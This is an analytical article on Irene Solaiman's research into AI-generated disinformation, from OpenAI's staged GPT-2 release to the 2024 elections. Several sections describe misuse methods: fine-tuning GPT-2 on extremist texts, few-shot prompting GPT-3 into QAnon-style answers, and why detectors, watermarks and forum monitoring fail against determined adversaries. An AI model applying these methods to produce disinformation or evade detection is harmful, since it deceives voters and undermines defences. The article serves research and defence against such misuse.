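# Irene Solaiman on generative AI and disinformation, from GPT-2 to elections

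## What did Solaiman and OpenAI think GPT-2 could do for disinformation?

Irene Solaiman is an American AI policy researcher who studies how companies release AI models and how people misuse them. Before entering the AI industry, she worked with US election officials on cybersecurity and countering disinformation, according to the author's note to her essay *Five Myths About How AI Will Affect 2024 Elections* (2024). At OpenAI, she started and led research on bias and social impact and led public policy, according to Aspen Digital's *Irene Solaiman*. She later built AI policy at the property company Zillow. In April 2022 she joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, as head of global policy, and became its chief policy officer in 2025.

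Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive; without that intent, it is misinformation. The worry that a language model could mass-produce disinformation became a public argument in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. Solaiman was the first author of the company's fullest account of the risk, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Its findings are the joint work of Solaiman, Brundage and thirteen others, some of them from outside OpenAI.

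### The model and its four releases

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, so it can continue any passage a user gives it. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

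GPT-2 wrote well enough to worry OpenAI, which listed the misuses it could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The underlying concern was cost, since a model that writes posts cheaply lets a disinformation campaign produce more on the same budget. So in February the company released only the smallest version. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the larger ones, but hoped to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to talk. OpenAI wrote of its decision that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

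In May this became a policy of staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, smallest version first, with time between steps to study the risks. OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. (OpenAI's earlier posts label the two smallest 117M and 345M.) MIT Technology Review's *Irene Solaiman* (2023) credits her with leading this approach, though neither the February announcement nor its May update includes her name.

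OpenAI had separate reasons for each release. In May it released the 355-million-parameter version, having judged that many groups could already train a model as capable. It also published about 250,000 output samples per model and setting, including samples from the versions it was still withholding, so that outsiders could study the text without having the model. Before the later releases, it drew on work by four outside partners, including a Middlebury team that tested extremist uses and a Cornell team that tested readers' trust.

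### Who might misuse it

In February OpenAI did not know how best to characterise the danger. Solaiman and colleagues report that, to learn more, staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They also consulted security experts and other AI researchers, and talked to policymakers in defence and intelligence. Staff built proofs of concept, or trial versions of a misuse, as well. For one of these, they fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

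The analysis sorts malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier is people with little of either, who may have an ideology or may just be curious. The report's example is the trolls who fed offensive phrases to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, until it repeated them and Microsoft took it down. GPT-2 did not learn from its users as Tay did, so Solaiman and colleagues thought this kind of poisoning unlikely. They expected malicious prompts instead, including long passages that steer the model towards a chosen style and topic.

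The middle tier can program moderately well and is willing to build a malicious product, such as a spambot or a generator of fake news articles. Since February, people had built and openly shared interfaces that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord. Solaiman and colleagues rated the potential for malicious use as high, because malicious groups organise on those platforms. But fitting such tools into a working operation is slow, so they rated the immediate risk from this tier as minimal.

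Advanced persistent threats (APTs), at the top, are skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state. The report describes them as the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but says the least about them. OpenAI wrote that it could not devote significant resources to fighting APTs, and that governments and specialist companies were better equipped to do so. One sentence notes that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, without naming the governments or describing the experiments.

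Forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those who took part showed little understanding of machine learning. A few stated explicit plans, but the monitors found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. By November, some forum users were still discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but there was no sign that anyone had written code for it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from the lower tiers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

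In 2019 it was still difficult to make GPT-2 produce convincing template messages consistently without a person checking them. Solaiman and her co-authors reasoned that this difficulty gave people an incentive to build a public interface for producing synthetic text at scale. They called such an interface a substantial threat and declined to predict when it would arrive. They cited two precedents, the DeepFakes app for face-swapped video and LOIC, a program for flooding websites with traffic, both of which let people carry out attacks they could not have built themselves. On this account, low-skilled actors were harmless mainly because the tools were hard to use, so easier tools could make them a threat.

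Forum monitoring uses public discussion as an early indicator of private development. This is reasonable for hobbyists and trolls, who tend to talk about what they are doing. An intelligence service or a well-run criminal group does not post its plans, so the absence of such posts is close to no evidence about what it is doing. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not rule out misuse and that nation-state actors are harder to monitor. OpenAI repeated in its November announcement that "we cannot be aware of all threats".

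The monitoring could also detect only people talking about GPT-2, not the text it produced, so it would have missed an operator who quietly posted that text under false names. And until November, the public had only the smaller versions of the model. Finding little sign of misuse in those nine months is some evidence about the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but weaker evidence than it is about the smaller ones.

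### Detecting the text

Besides watching the actors, one can try to detect machine-written text, and Solaiman and colleagues began with a deliberately simple classifier. It breaks a passage into single words and word pairs, gives more weight to rarer ones, and learns which patterns go with machine text. Half the test set was human-written and half was synthetic, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier was right 88% of the time on text from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, but only 74% of the time on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

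Detection accuracy also depended a good deal on the generator's settings. When the team restricted GPT-2 to its 40 most likely words at each step, which makes its prose more predictable, the same classifier scored 97% on the smallest model and 93% on the largest. But an adversary chooses these settings and can also fine-tune the model. When the team fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews without retraining the detector, accuracy fell to 76%.

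For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text, to tell GPT-2's output from human web pages. It identified text from the 1.5-billion-parameter version with about 95% accuracy. Accuracy passed 90% only when the text reached about 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts.

A detector with 95% accuracy would be close to useless on a platform where few posts are synthetic. If 1% of 10,000 posts are synthetic and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it catches 95 of the 100 synthetic posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human posts. More than four in five flagged posts are then the work of real people. The test set hides this problem because half its posts are synthetic. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would flag about 100 synthetic posts and about 10 human ones, and a moderator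 could work with that list.

In August, OpenAI estimated that a deployed detection system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on a variety of generated text. It put the accuracy of existing methods in the low to mid-90s. In November, OpenAI judged that its own detector, which was 95% accurate, was too weak to use alone. It released the detector to help research, but acknowledged that adversaries could use it to practise evading detection.

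Solaiman and colleagues therefore put more trust in metadata, the information around a post: how long the text took to write, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. They gave two reasons. First, a perfect generator would produce text with the same statistical distribution as human text, so no one could detect it from the words alone. Second, Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all described already using such signals against human-run campaigns, and the signals work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Solaiman and colleagues did not think metadata would solve the problem, but they took "some reassurance" from it that lowering the cost of writing would not by itself be enough to enable major misuse.

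AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, had reached a similar view in February, and Packt Hub summarised its reasoning. In 2017 a botnet had posted millions of comments against net neutrality on a website of the US Federal Communications Commission. Researchers could identify them by simple pattern-matching on the text. AI Village argued that this method would have failed if GPT-2 had written the comments. But bots that promote content also log in, visit one post and leave, which people seldom do, and better text would not change that behaviour.

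### The dispute over withholding the model

Many researchers thought OpenAI should never have held GPT-2 back. The loudest charge was hype, and Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reports accusations of a media stunt. The EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before the research came out, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, was less dismissive. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed that there was no algorithmic leap but argued that the critics had missed the point, since showing that something can be done is often the hard part.

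The 2019 report does not directly address the charge of hype. It comes closest when it lowers its estimate of the threat from lower-tier actors and finds that press attention had prompted the forum talk about misuse. That finding somewhat supports the critics, because if publicity gave trolls the idea, the way OpenAI announced GPT-2 was itself a small risk.

Hugh Zhang raised a more substantial objection, about open research, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, which society must lock away, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once everybody knows about them. People learned to doubt photographs, for example, once they knew about Photoshop. He added that nobody can verify results from a model they cannot examine, and that OpenAI's hand-picked sample described unicorns with one horn in one sentence and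 four in the next. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, doubted the comparison with Photoshop, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Solaiman and colleagues accepted some of Zhang's case. They too wanted the public to become more sceptical, and defended the nine months partly as giving people time to do so. On verification, they pointed to the partners who had received the larger models under legal agreements. They admitted that negotiating each agreement separately does not scale, and that private sharing could disadvantage researchers who lack computing power. Zhang would have allowed a short delay with a fixed end date, but OpenAI had committed only to discussing the matter again in six months.

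The team behind GROVER, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that releasing it would help defenders. GROVER could also detect generated news, and the team reported that the largest version was 92% accurate on text from GROVER models. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers argued that a strong generator is the best tool for spotting generated news and that defenders need one to study attacks. He thought the danger was small at the time because propaganda has to stay on message and GROVER still needed a lot of human steering. Even so, his team published only the smaller versions and gave the largest to over 30 research groups that applied.

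Solaiman and colleagues answered this argument by saying that release also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. They also found that RoBERTa, which is not built to generate text, detected GPT-2's output more accurately than a GPT-2 of equal capacity did. This was evidence against the argument's technical premise. Defenders still need samples from the large model to train such a detector, but a developer can publish samples without releasing the model, as OpenAI did in May. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which examined this debate, likewise concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security, where the argument originated.

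OpenAI could not answer the objection that others could replicate GPT-2, and it did not really try to. In February Howard estimated that a copy would cost roughly $100,000, about half of it for computing and the rest for trial and error. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a version but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. In his post *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, he described it as significantly worse than the original. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000 and noted that the two students had no earlier experience with language models.

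Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated actors could build the model themselves. Staged release had gained some time, and they expected it to affect mainly low- and middle-tier actors. Howard had argued in the first week that the most serious threat was a foreign power with $100,000 to spend on an election, and that withholding the model would not stop it but would stop small organisations, including those that might have used the model to build defences.

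## What did the Middlebury and Cornell studies find?

OpenAI gave four outside groups access to versions of GPT-2 that the public could not yet download. Each group signed a non-commercial legal agreement to use the model, drew text from the larger versions through a secure interface, or did both. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use GPT-2. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University government professor, and Miles McCain, founder of the group Politiwatch, examined whether readers believe its text. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias in GPT-2's output, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still detect that output after the model is fine-tuned.

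Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the standard agreement. Partners could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it on, and had to update OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The Middlebury and Cornell researchers also became co-authors of the 2019 report. OpenAI therefore had more say over these studies than a company should have over an outside audit.

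### Extremist text from a fine-tuned GPT-2

When CTEC announced the partnership, its researcher Alex Newhouse said the team was investigating how "extreme actors may fine-tune language models to scale up information operations". Newhouse and his colleagues Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie focused more on commentary than on fake news. Extremists try to flood the conversations under popular YouTube videos or in Facebook groups, where the slant of a post may matter more than its content. Posts from a model with the right slant could introduce newcomers to an ideology and signal to people who already hold it.

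The team compiled a collection of texts for each of four ideologies: white supremacism, jihadism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism. The texts included manifestos, speeches, magazine issues and works of political philosophy. The team fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 model on each collection and gave all four the same opening words, "The greatest danger facing the world today is". To test whether a model could stay consistent with its ideology over a longer text, the team fed the last sentence of each reply back in as the next prompt, three times, and joined the four passages. Each model produced about 50 of these longer texts.

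Ideology is hard to score, so the team measured two proxies for it. One was the ten most distinctive words in each model's output, meaning words that model used often and the others seldom used. Ordinary GPT-2's words covered many subjects, while the fine-tuned models' words fitted their ideologies. The other was topic clustering, in which software groups texts by the words they share. The outputs clustered clearly by ideology. A second clustering method gave less clear results. One of its four topics is mostly everyday words such as "say" and "go", and another lists "european" and "nation" alongside "anarchist".

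CTEC concluded that GPT-2 is fairly quick to absorb "the nuances of the ideology it is trained on". "Nuances" seems generous, because both proxies track vocabulary, and a fine-tuned model would be expected to pick up the vocabulary of its training texts. At one point the white supremacist model produced several lines arguing against Christianity before returning to its usual theme. The team traced this to a manifesto that sets out opposing arguments in order to rebut them, which the model had reproduced without distinguishing them from the author's own views.

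CTEC had not yet tested whether readers would have noticed. Solaiman and colleagues credit CTEC with confirming that fine-tuning makes GPT-2's text seem more human, but CTEC's own appendix to the report describes no test on readers and lists a survey of experts and lay people only as a plan.

### Catching an actor instead of a post

CTEC also tested its texts with GROVER, the news-writing model that can detect machine-generated text. GROVER was much less accurate on the fine-tuned models' output than on ordinary GPT-2's, because detectors of this kind learn the quirks of particular generators, and fine-tuning changes them. GROVER improves quickly when given even a few samples from a new model, but an extremist group is unlikely to supply them. CTEC judged real-time detection of fake extremist text to be unrealistic for now.

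GROVER missed most of the machine-written texts, but it almost never flagged a human text as machine-written. CTEC therefore argued that if it flags even 1 or 2% of what one account or network posts, an analyst has reasonable grounds to suspect that a language model is involved. Judging a whole body of text at once partly avoids the problem of false alarms, which makes detectors so weak on single posts.

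The argument depends on how often the detector flags human text by mistake. Suppose GROVER flags 15 of a network's 1,000 texts. If it wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, a network posting only human text would produce about one flag, so 15 would be very suspicious. If it wrongly flags one in 100, the same network would produce about ten, and 15 would be weak evidence. CTEC reported near-100% accuracy on human text, but from a small sample. A detector that made no mistakes on 100 human texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. The idea is sound, but it needed a much larger test on human writing before anyone could act on it.

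### What changed with GPT-3

CTEC returned to the subject when OpenAI built GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, found that GPT-3 eliminated most of the work that misuse had required, because it needed only a few examples of the desired text in the prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken them 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, chosen to match the means of a group without state backing. The fine-tuned model's output always sounded like a manifesto, and they could not easily switch a model from one ideology to another.

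McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3 factual questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and got neutral and largely correct answers. When they put three slanted question-and-answer pairs before the same questions, GPT-3 answered as a believer would. It could also imitate a forum thread with several speakers, and write Russian from English instructions, though with more grammatical mistakes. The researchers published only first or second attempts, to avoid picking flattering examples.

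OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface it controlled, not as a download. McGuffie and Newhouse called the company's safeguards strong and saw the main risk in copycat models without such safeguards. The 2019 report had warned that an easy public interface would help unskilled actors, and GPT-3 showed how little skill such actors would need. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a Georgetown University study of GPT-3, adds that the model's faults, such as wandering narratives and a tendency to extreme views, matter less in disinformation than elsewhere.

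McGuffie and Newhouse were less able to show that the text would radicalise anyone. They drew four features of online radicalisation from earlier research, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement, and judged for themselves whether GPT-3's output had them. They recommended surveying readers but did not do so themselves. They also thought that synthetic text might be less effective among extremists because extremists distrust outsiders.

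### The first Cornell study: hand-picked stories

Kreps and McCain showed GPT-2's text to readers. They imagined a campaign in which a person writes the opening of a news story and GPT-2 writes the rest, and used a real *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. *Not Your Father’s Bots*, Majalla's reprint of their *Foreign Affairs* article, explains that they chose this subject because American opinion of North Korea was negative but seemed open to change. Almost 90% of Americans viewed North Korea unfavourably, but the share who named it as their country's greatest enemy had fallen from 51% in 2018 to 15% in 2019.

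The researchers generated 20 continuations with each model size and kept the three or four most readable. For each text, they recruited 100 to 125 readers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. About 66% of readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version (355M) credible. Around 75% found those from the 774M and 1.5B versions credible, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. One of the 774M stories scored higher than the real article.

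The selection removed some very bad text, including a story that misspelled Kim Jong-un's name and broke off into a long passage about Easter cake. But it missed some errors, according to the methods *Appendix* (2020) to the later journal article. The appendix gives a nonexistent congressional committee and the claim that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim's father as examples of errors that ruled a story out, but both appear in stories shown to readers of the 355M text. Most of those readers still found the text credible, which suggests that they were not checking facts very hard.

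The design also favoured GPT-2, because every synthetic story opened with one or two paragraphs of real *Times* reporting. This fits the scenario Kreps and McCain had in mind, but readers were partly rating a professional journalist's work. Kreps and McCain also surveyed readers of the three model sizes on different dates, which makes the comparison between sizes less reliable.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* cited the study in August 2019 as evidence that synthetic text can convince people. MIT Technology Review went further, reporting that readers believed GPT-2's outputs "to be genuine news articles" nearly as often as stories from the *Times*. Kreps and McCain had asked how credible each story was, on a four-step scale, but not whether it came from a newspaper or whether a person had written it.

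### The second Cornell study: no human editor

Hand-picked stories show a model's best output, but a campaign that wants thousands of articles may not have time to select them. In October 2019 Kreps and McCain therefore automated the whole process. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of the same *Times* article. A short program removed stray advertisements, newsletter notices and unfinished last lines, but discarded no stories. About 200 people per model then each read a different story.

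Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear their story was, each from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The mean was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. If the rescaling was even, the second-best answer to all three questions gives a score of 7, and lowering one of those answers by one step gives a 6. So the typical reader of the largest model's text found it somewhat credible, and the gap between the largest and smallest of these three models is a little less than one step on one question.

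Many readers noticed inaccuracies or missing sources but justified their rating by saying that the story was plausible. One reader of a 1.5B story reasoned that "all bets are off with Trump as president". Others were more alert, and one objected that a 355M story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the stories, an idea that would not have occurred to many people in 2019.

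These comments help explain why the scores were so close. According to Solaiman and colleagues, larger models improved more on accuracy than on believability or clarity, but believability mattered more to readers. Greater accuracy therefore does little to raise a model's score among readers who forgive factual errors.

### How the scores affected the release

OpenAI decided to publish the full 1.5B model partly because its output seemed only slightly more credible than the 774M model's. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company wrote that the results made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model". The 774M model was already public, so the right question was how much harm the larger one would add.

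The difference between the largest model and the 774M model was not statistically significant, but with 200 readers per model, this is weak evidence that they are equally dangerous. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers. They also thought the largest model's best stories were better, since 19 of its 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. That gap is only five readers, and a later test on the full spread of scores also found no significant difference.

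The bigger jump in credibility, 0.65 points, was between the 355M and 774M models, but OpenAI had already released the 774M model two months before the survey. A company that releases models in steps can always find that the next step is small. Credibility was also only one part of the risk, since OpenAI had found in its own tests that the 1.5B model's text was harder for a simple classifier to detect.

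### From credible to persuasive

The work appeared in a journal in November 2020 as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), with Miles Brundage of OpenAI as a third author. The three disclosed his employment at OpenAI and the non-disclosure agreement that came with early access. Kreps paid for the research herself, and the data are public. The article adds an experiment on partisanship, with 1,506 people and a more divisive subject, caravans of Central American migrants heading for the US border.

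The researchers took stories from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News and had the 1.5B model continue each from its first sentence. Without seeing the outlet's name, readers saw the original, the GPT-2 version, or the GPT-2 version with a warning. Kreps and colleagues found that partisans gave the most credence to the original story that suited their politics. The warning made Democrats trust the GPT-2 version of the Huffington Post story less, but didn't change their view of the Fox version, which they already hardly believed. The warning mentioned doctored images and false attributions as well as AI-generated content, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of learning that a machine wrote the text.

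None of the stories changed readers' views on immigration levels or their support for a border wall. Kreps and colleagues concluded that sounding credible "is not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation", at least on the topics they had studied. This is the most important result of the Cornell work, and the 2019 report does not include it. The credibility scores that OpenAI used measure whether readers find a text believable at first, but a campaign also needs those readers to change their minds or act.

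The journal abstract is less careful. It describes people as "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text", but the researchers didn't ask readers to make that distinction in the first two experiments. The samples were also unusual, since more than half of the readers had a college degree, compared with about a third of Americans, and about half were Democrats. Kreps and McCain argued that educated readers would spot errors more quickly, so the scores might understate how credible the public would find the text. Graduates were generally less credulous in the partisanship experiment, which supports this argument. However, the comparison of model sizes used a single story about a distant country, and few readers could check its details.

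The finding that opinions did not change is also limited, because each person read one article and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas a real campaign can repeat itself for months. Kreps and McCain wrote in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that the Russian Internet Research Agency, which spread disinformation around the 2016 US election, was trying to entrench existing attitudes rather than change them. Another tactic is to produce so much noise that citizens stop listening. An experiment that measures whether people change their minds would miss both. The researchers asked readers whether they would share a story on social media, but did not track whether anyone shared it or how anyone voted.

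## What has Solaiman said about AI and elections since GPT-2?

The 2019 report covered one model, which generated text. When Solaiman next wrote at length about releasing models, in 2023, she was working at Hugging Face, and the public could also use models that generated images and voices. She discussed elections a year later, in an interview and an essay.

### Release as a scale

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model. At the first level, only the developer has access. The second is staged release, as with GPT-2. The third is hosted access through a website, and the fourth is access through an API, which lets other software send the model requests. At the fifth level, people can download the model. At the sixth, the model is fully open, and its training data and code are public too. Hugging Face funded the paper.

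Disinformation takes up little of it. Solaiman lists it among the malicious uses that can do "destructive institutional harm", and expects the potential for harm to grow as models improve. She thinks limiting access prevents some misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can track users, cap how much they generate and block them. Once people can download the model, its developer has trouble tracking misuse, and users can more easily disable safeguards such as content filters. Cutting off a region at war may prevent some disinformation, but it also deprives everyone else there of the model.

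Solaiman also wanted disinformation experts to start work while the risk was still low. Her example was the Middlebury research, which began with GPT-2 and so had a baseline for GPT-3. This reasoning is much like that behind staged release, which can easily fail. The paper includes the case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only on its own servers in 2022. The model's weights (its trained parameters) leaked 12 days later.

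In November 2023 Solaiman gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. According to the transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she said that an open model may still be inaccessible to researchers who lack the computing power to run it. She did not discuss elections or disinformation at the session, but she later applied this distinction between openness and access to both. She also said that regulators should treat what they hear from industry with some scepticism, and noted that she was speaking from industry herself.

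The committee's chair pointed out that a flawed model does not disappear when a new version comes out. Solaiman replied that Hugging Face can take a model's weights down from its platform. Removing them stops new downloads only on that site, and people who already have the model keep it.

### Old threats and easier tools

At least 64 countries held elections in 2024. That spring, in a Proof News interview titled *AI Watermarking Is Not Going to Save Us*, the journalist Julia Angwin asked Solaiman what the biggest problem in that year's elections would be. Solaiman gave a fuller answer in June in her *Five Myths* essay for Tech Policy Press.

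Solaiman started from the view that AI modifies existing threats. She had studied the influence operations of 2016 and monitored the 2018 midterms, and people could fake photographs with Photoshop long before either. But now anyone with a decent internet connection could make a believable fake. She thought this change mattered least for text. People can already make up facts cheaply without help, she wrote, and AI-generated text may not be any cheaper.

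Solaiman's claim is hard to reconcile with the concern in the 2019 report that a model would let a campaign write more on the same budget. Inventing one lie costs almost nothing, but writing a thousand differently worded versions of it in a language the campaign's staff do not speak is expensive. McGuffie and Newhouse had already shown that GPT-3 could write passable Russian from English instructions. The claim fits a lone troll much better than an organised influence operation.

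Solaiman's main concerns for democracy are obstruction of voting and loss of trust in information and democratic institutions. Cyberattacks on voter databases, interference with official records, and false information about how and where to vote could obstruct voting. Disinformation about candidates, processes and results could erode trust. She is less worried about AI changing people's votes, because many voters decide long before election day. She also did not know of any AI in US election machinery. Ballot scanners are older technology, and she considers them reliable.

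The Cornell finding that credible stories left readers' political views unchanged gives some reason to rank obstruction so high, although Solaiman does not cite it. A false message about a polling place can stop someone who already meant to vote without changing their views, and they only have to believe it for a day.

Solaiman argues that the story that AI is influential can erode trust, even where the fakes themselves have little effect. If so, warnings about AI can erode trust too, including her own essay, which opens by calling AI a threat to the 2024 elections. She cites a survey in 29 countries in which 60% of voters worried that AI would make disinformation worse. She does not discuss how to warn people without adding to that worry.

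### Cloned voices and the Biden robocall

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Solaiman returns to this call several times in the essay. She regards cloning a person's voice without consent as a harm in itself, which the caller made worse by targeting voters. She writes that the clone "was not from an open model" but does not name the tool. Besides cloning the voice, someone had to obtain the phone numbers of voters in the region and plan the campaign.

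The robocall is a good example of obstruction, and it shows that someone can attempt it with a closed tool. It is weaker evidence that the need to distribute a message protects voters. The caller did have to distribute the recording, but that was not very difficult, since campaigns have used phone lists and automatic diallers for decades.

Solaiman also told Angwin that a couple of weeks before the interview, someone had cloned her voice for marketing without asking her. People close to her could tell it was not her only because the clone spoke Chinese, which she does not. The tool was closed, but it offered a free trial and required no technical background. Its provider said users needed consent to clone a voice but evidently did not enforce this. Solaiman said she did not legally own the recording. Hugging Face sent a takedown request, and the other side complied out of goodwill.

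These cases help explain why she worries more about voices than about text. She considered realistic audio and video the most pressing threats, with fewer safeguards, and told Angwin there was no good way to detect a cloned voice. She advised agreeing on a safe word with family and friends. The consent problem also extended beyond one provider. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that most voice-cloning platforms that restrict cloning without consent do not ask for proof of consent.

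However, the ranking may partly reflect which fakes get noticed. When a robocall clones a president's voice, the president can deny having made the call, and reporters have a story. Text that an operator posts under hundreds of invented names doesn't impersonate a real person, so nobody can deny having written it. Famous cases will therefore tend to involve voices and faces even if text does as much harm. This doesn't undermine Solaiman's argument about safeguards, but the robocall is not enough to show which medium is more dangerous.

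### Watermarks and detectors

Watermarking means placing a signal in AI output that marks it as AI-made. In 2023 Solaiman noted that nobody had yet publicly deployed it at scale for large generative systems. A year later she called it promising as research but not ready for elections. She praised OpenAI's work on watermarking images from its generator DALL·E, but pointed out that the mark does not survive cropping or a screenshot. She was harsher about detectors, writing in the essay that text detectors had failed and produced disastrous false positives, and that image and video detectors were not much better.

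She also argues that, even if the technology worked perfectly, labelling an image as synthetic would not change the minds of voters committed to a conspiracy theory. She recalls that in 2016 some Americans saw parallels between a candidate and Satanic figures. Labelling "Shrimp Jesus", a viral AI image, would do little to reduce its appeal to people inclined to believe in such things.

This proves less than it seems to. Most voters are not committed conspiracy theorists, and a label might help an undecided reader, or a journalist with ten minutes to check a picture. Cropping and screenshots also defeat simple marks, such as a logo in the corner or a note in the file's data, but researchers were already trying to build invisible marks that resist tampering, as Solaiman's own 2023 paper describes. An imperfect watermark could still catch careless users. But Solaiman seems clearly right that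 it cannot catch the people who matter most in an influence operation, because they have every reason to remove the mark or to use a model that never adds one.

### Reaching an audience

If fakes are easy to make and hard to label, the remaining obstacle is getting people to see them. Solaiman argues that anyone who wants to influence voters, from a state to "a teenager with an odd sense of humor", needs powerful distribution. This fits the 2019 report's preference for metadata over wording.

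Solaiman and colleagues put the point more strongly in 2025, writing that AI-generated disinformation "is only as impactful as its distribution". They support this with her own essay and one article by Simon, Altay and Mercier, which argues that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. That is thin support for such a general claim. They add that the concern can change with time and with major events such as elections.

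How easily a fake can be distributed also depends partly on its content. The robocall needed a phone list, but the fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, which Solaiman also mentions, needed only social media users who wanted to share them. People will spread a fake for free if it is striking enough. Better tools for making fakes can therefore make distribution easier too, at least on social media, and treating distribution as a separate hurdle overlooks this.

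### Who could still act

The last of the five myths is that it was too late to do anything. Solaiman agreed that there was no time for new laws before the 2024 votes, but proposed narrower measures. She wanted election officials and campaigns to direct voters to reliable sources, as American secretaries of state were doing with their #TrustedInfo2024 campaign. She said social media companies and newsrooms needed people who could verify content and knew which official to call, including in poorer countries and in languages other than English. She wanted AI companies to enforce their licences and terms of service so that misuse has legal consequences. She advised voters to check claims before acting on them and not to ask chatbots how to vote, because chatbots make things up.

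Angwin asked whether AI companies' pledges about elections meant anything. Solaiman answered that a list of commitments is part of accountability and better than nothing. This modest defence points to a weakness in her proposals, nearly all of which were voluntary. She said that platforms without the necessary staff should already have hired them, but nothing she proposed would have made them do so. In 2023 she had written that enforcing licences is costly, and that it is difficult for downloadable models because nobody can fully monitor their use. A licence would also do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

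### Open models, or easy ones?

The most contested myth is that open-source models are more dangerous. Solaiman says people confuse openness, which is whether people can download a model's components, with access, which is how easily a person can use it. The tool that cloned her voice was closed, but anyone could try it for free. An amateur who wants to disrupt an election will get further with that tool than with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta that takes at least $200,000 worth of chips to run, as Solaiman and colleagues calculate.

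In the essay she adds that there is no definitive evidence that open models notably increase the risk to elections. She expects a system capable of high-quality fakes to need more computing power than most people have, and thinks well-resourced states may build their own systems anyway.

The argument from evidence is the weakest of these. Someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer, so investigators often can't tell which model produced a fake. They would probably find little evidence of misuse even if people were misusing open models. The 2019 forum monitoring had the same flaw.

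The argument from cost is weaker now. *Beyond Release* itself mentions a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer and has 8 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2. The largest models may be out of an amateur's reach, but the Cornell studies suggest that a smaller model can write a believable news story.

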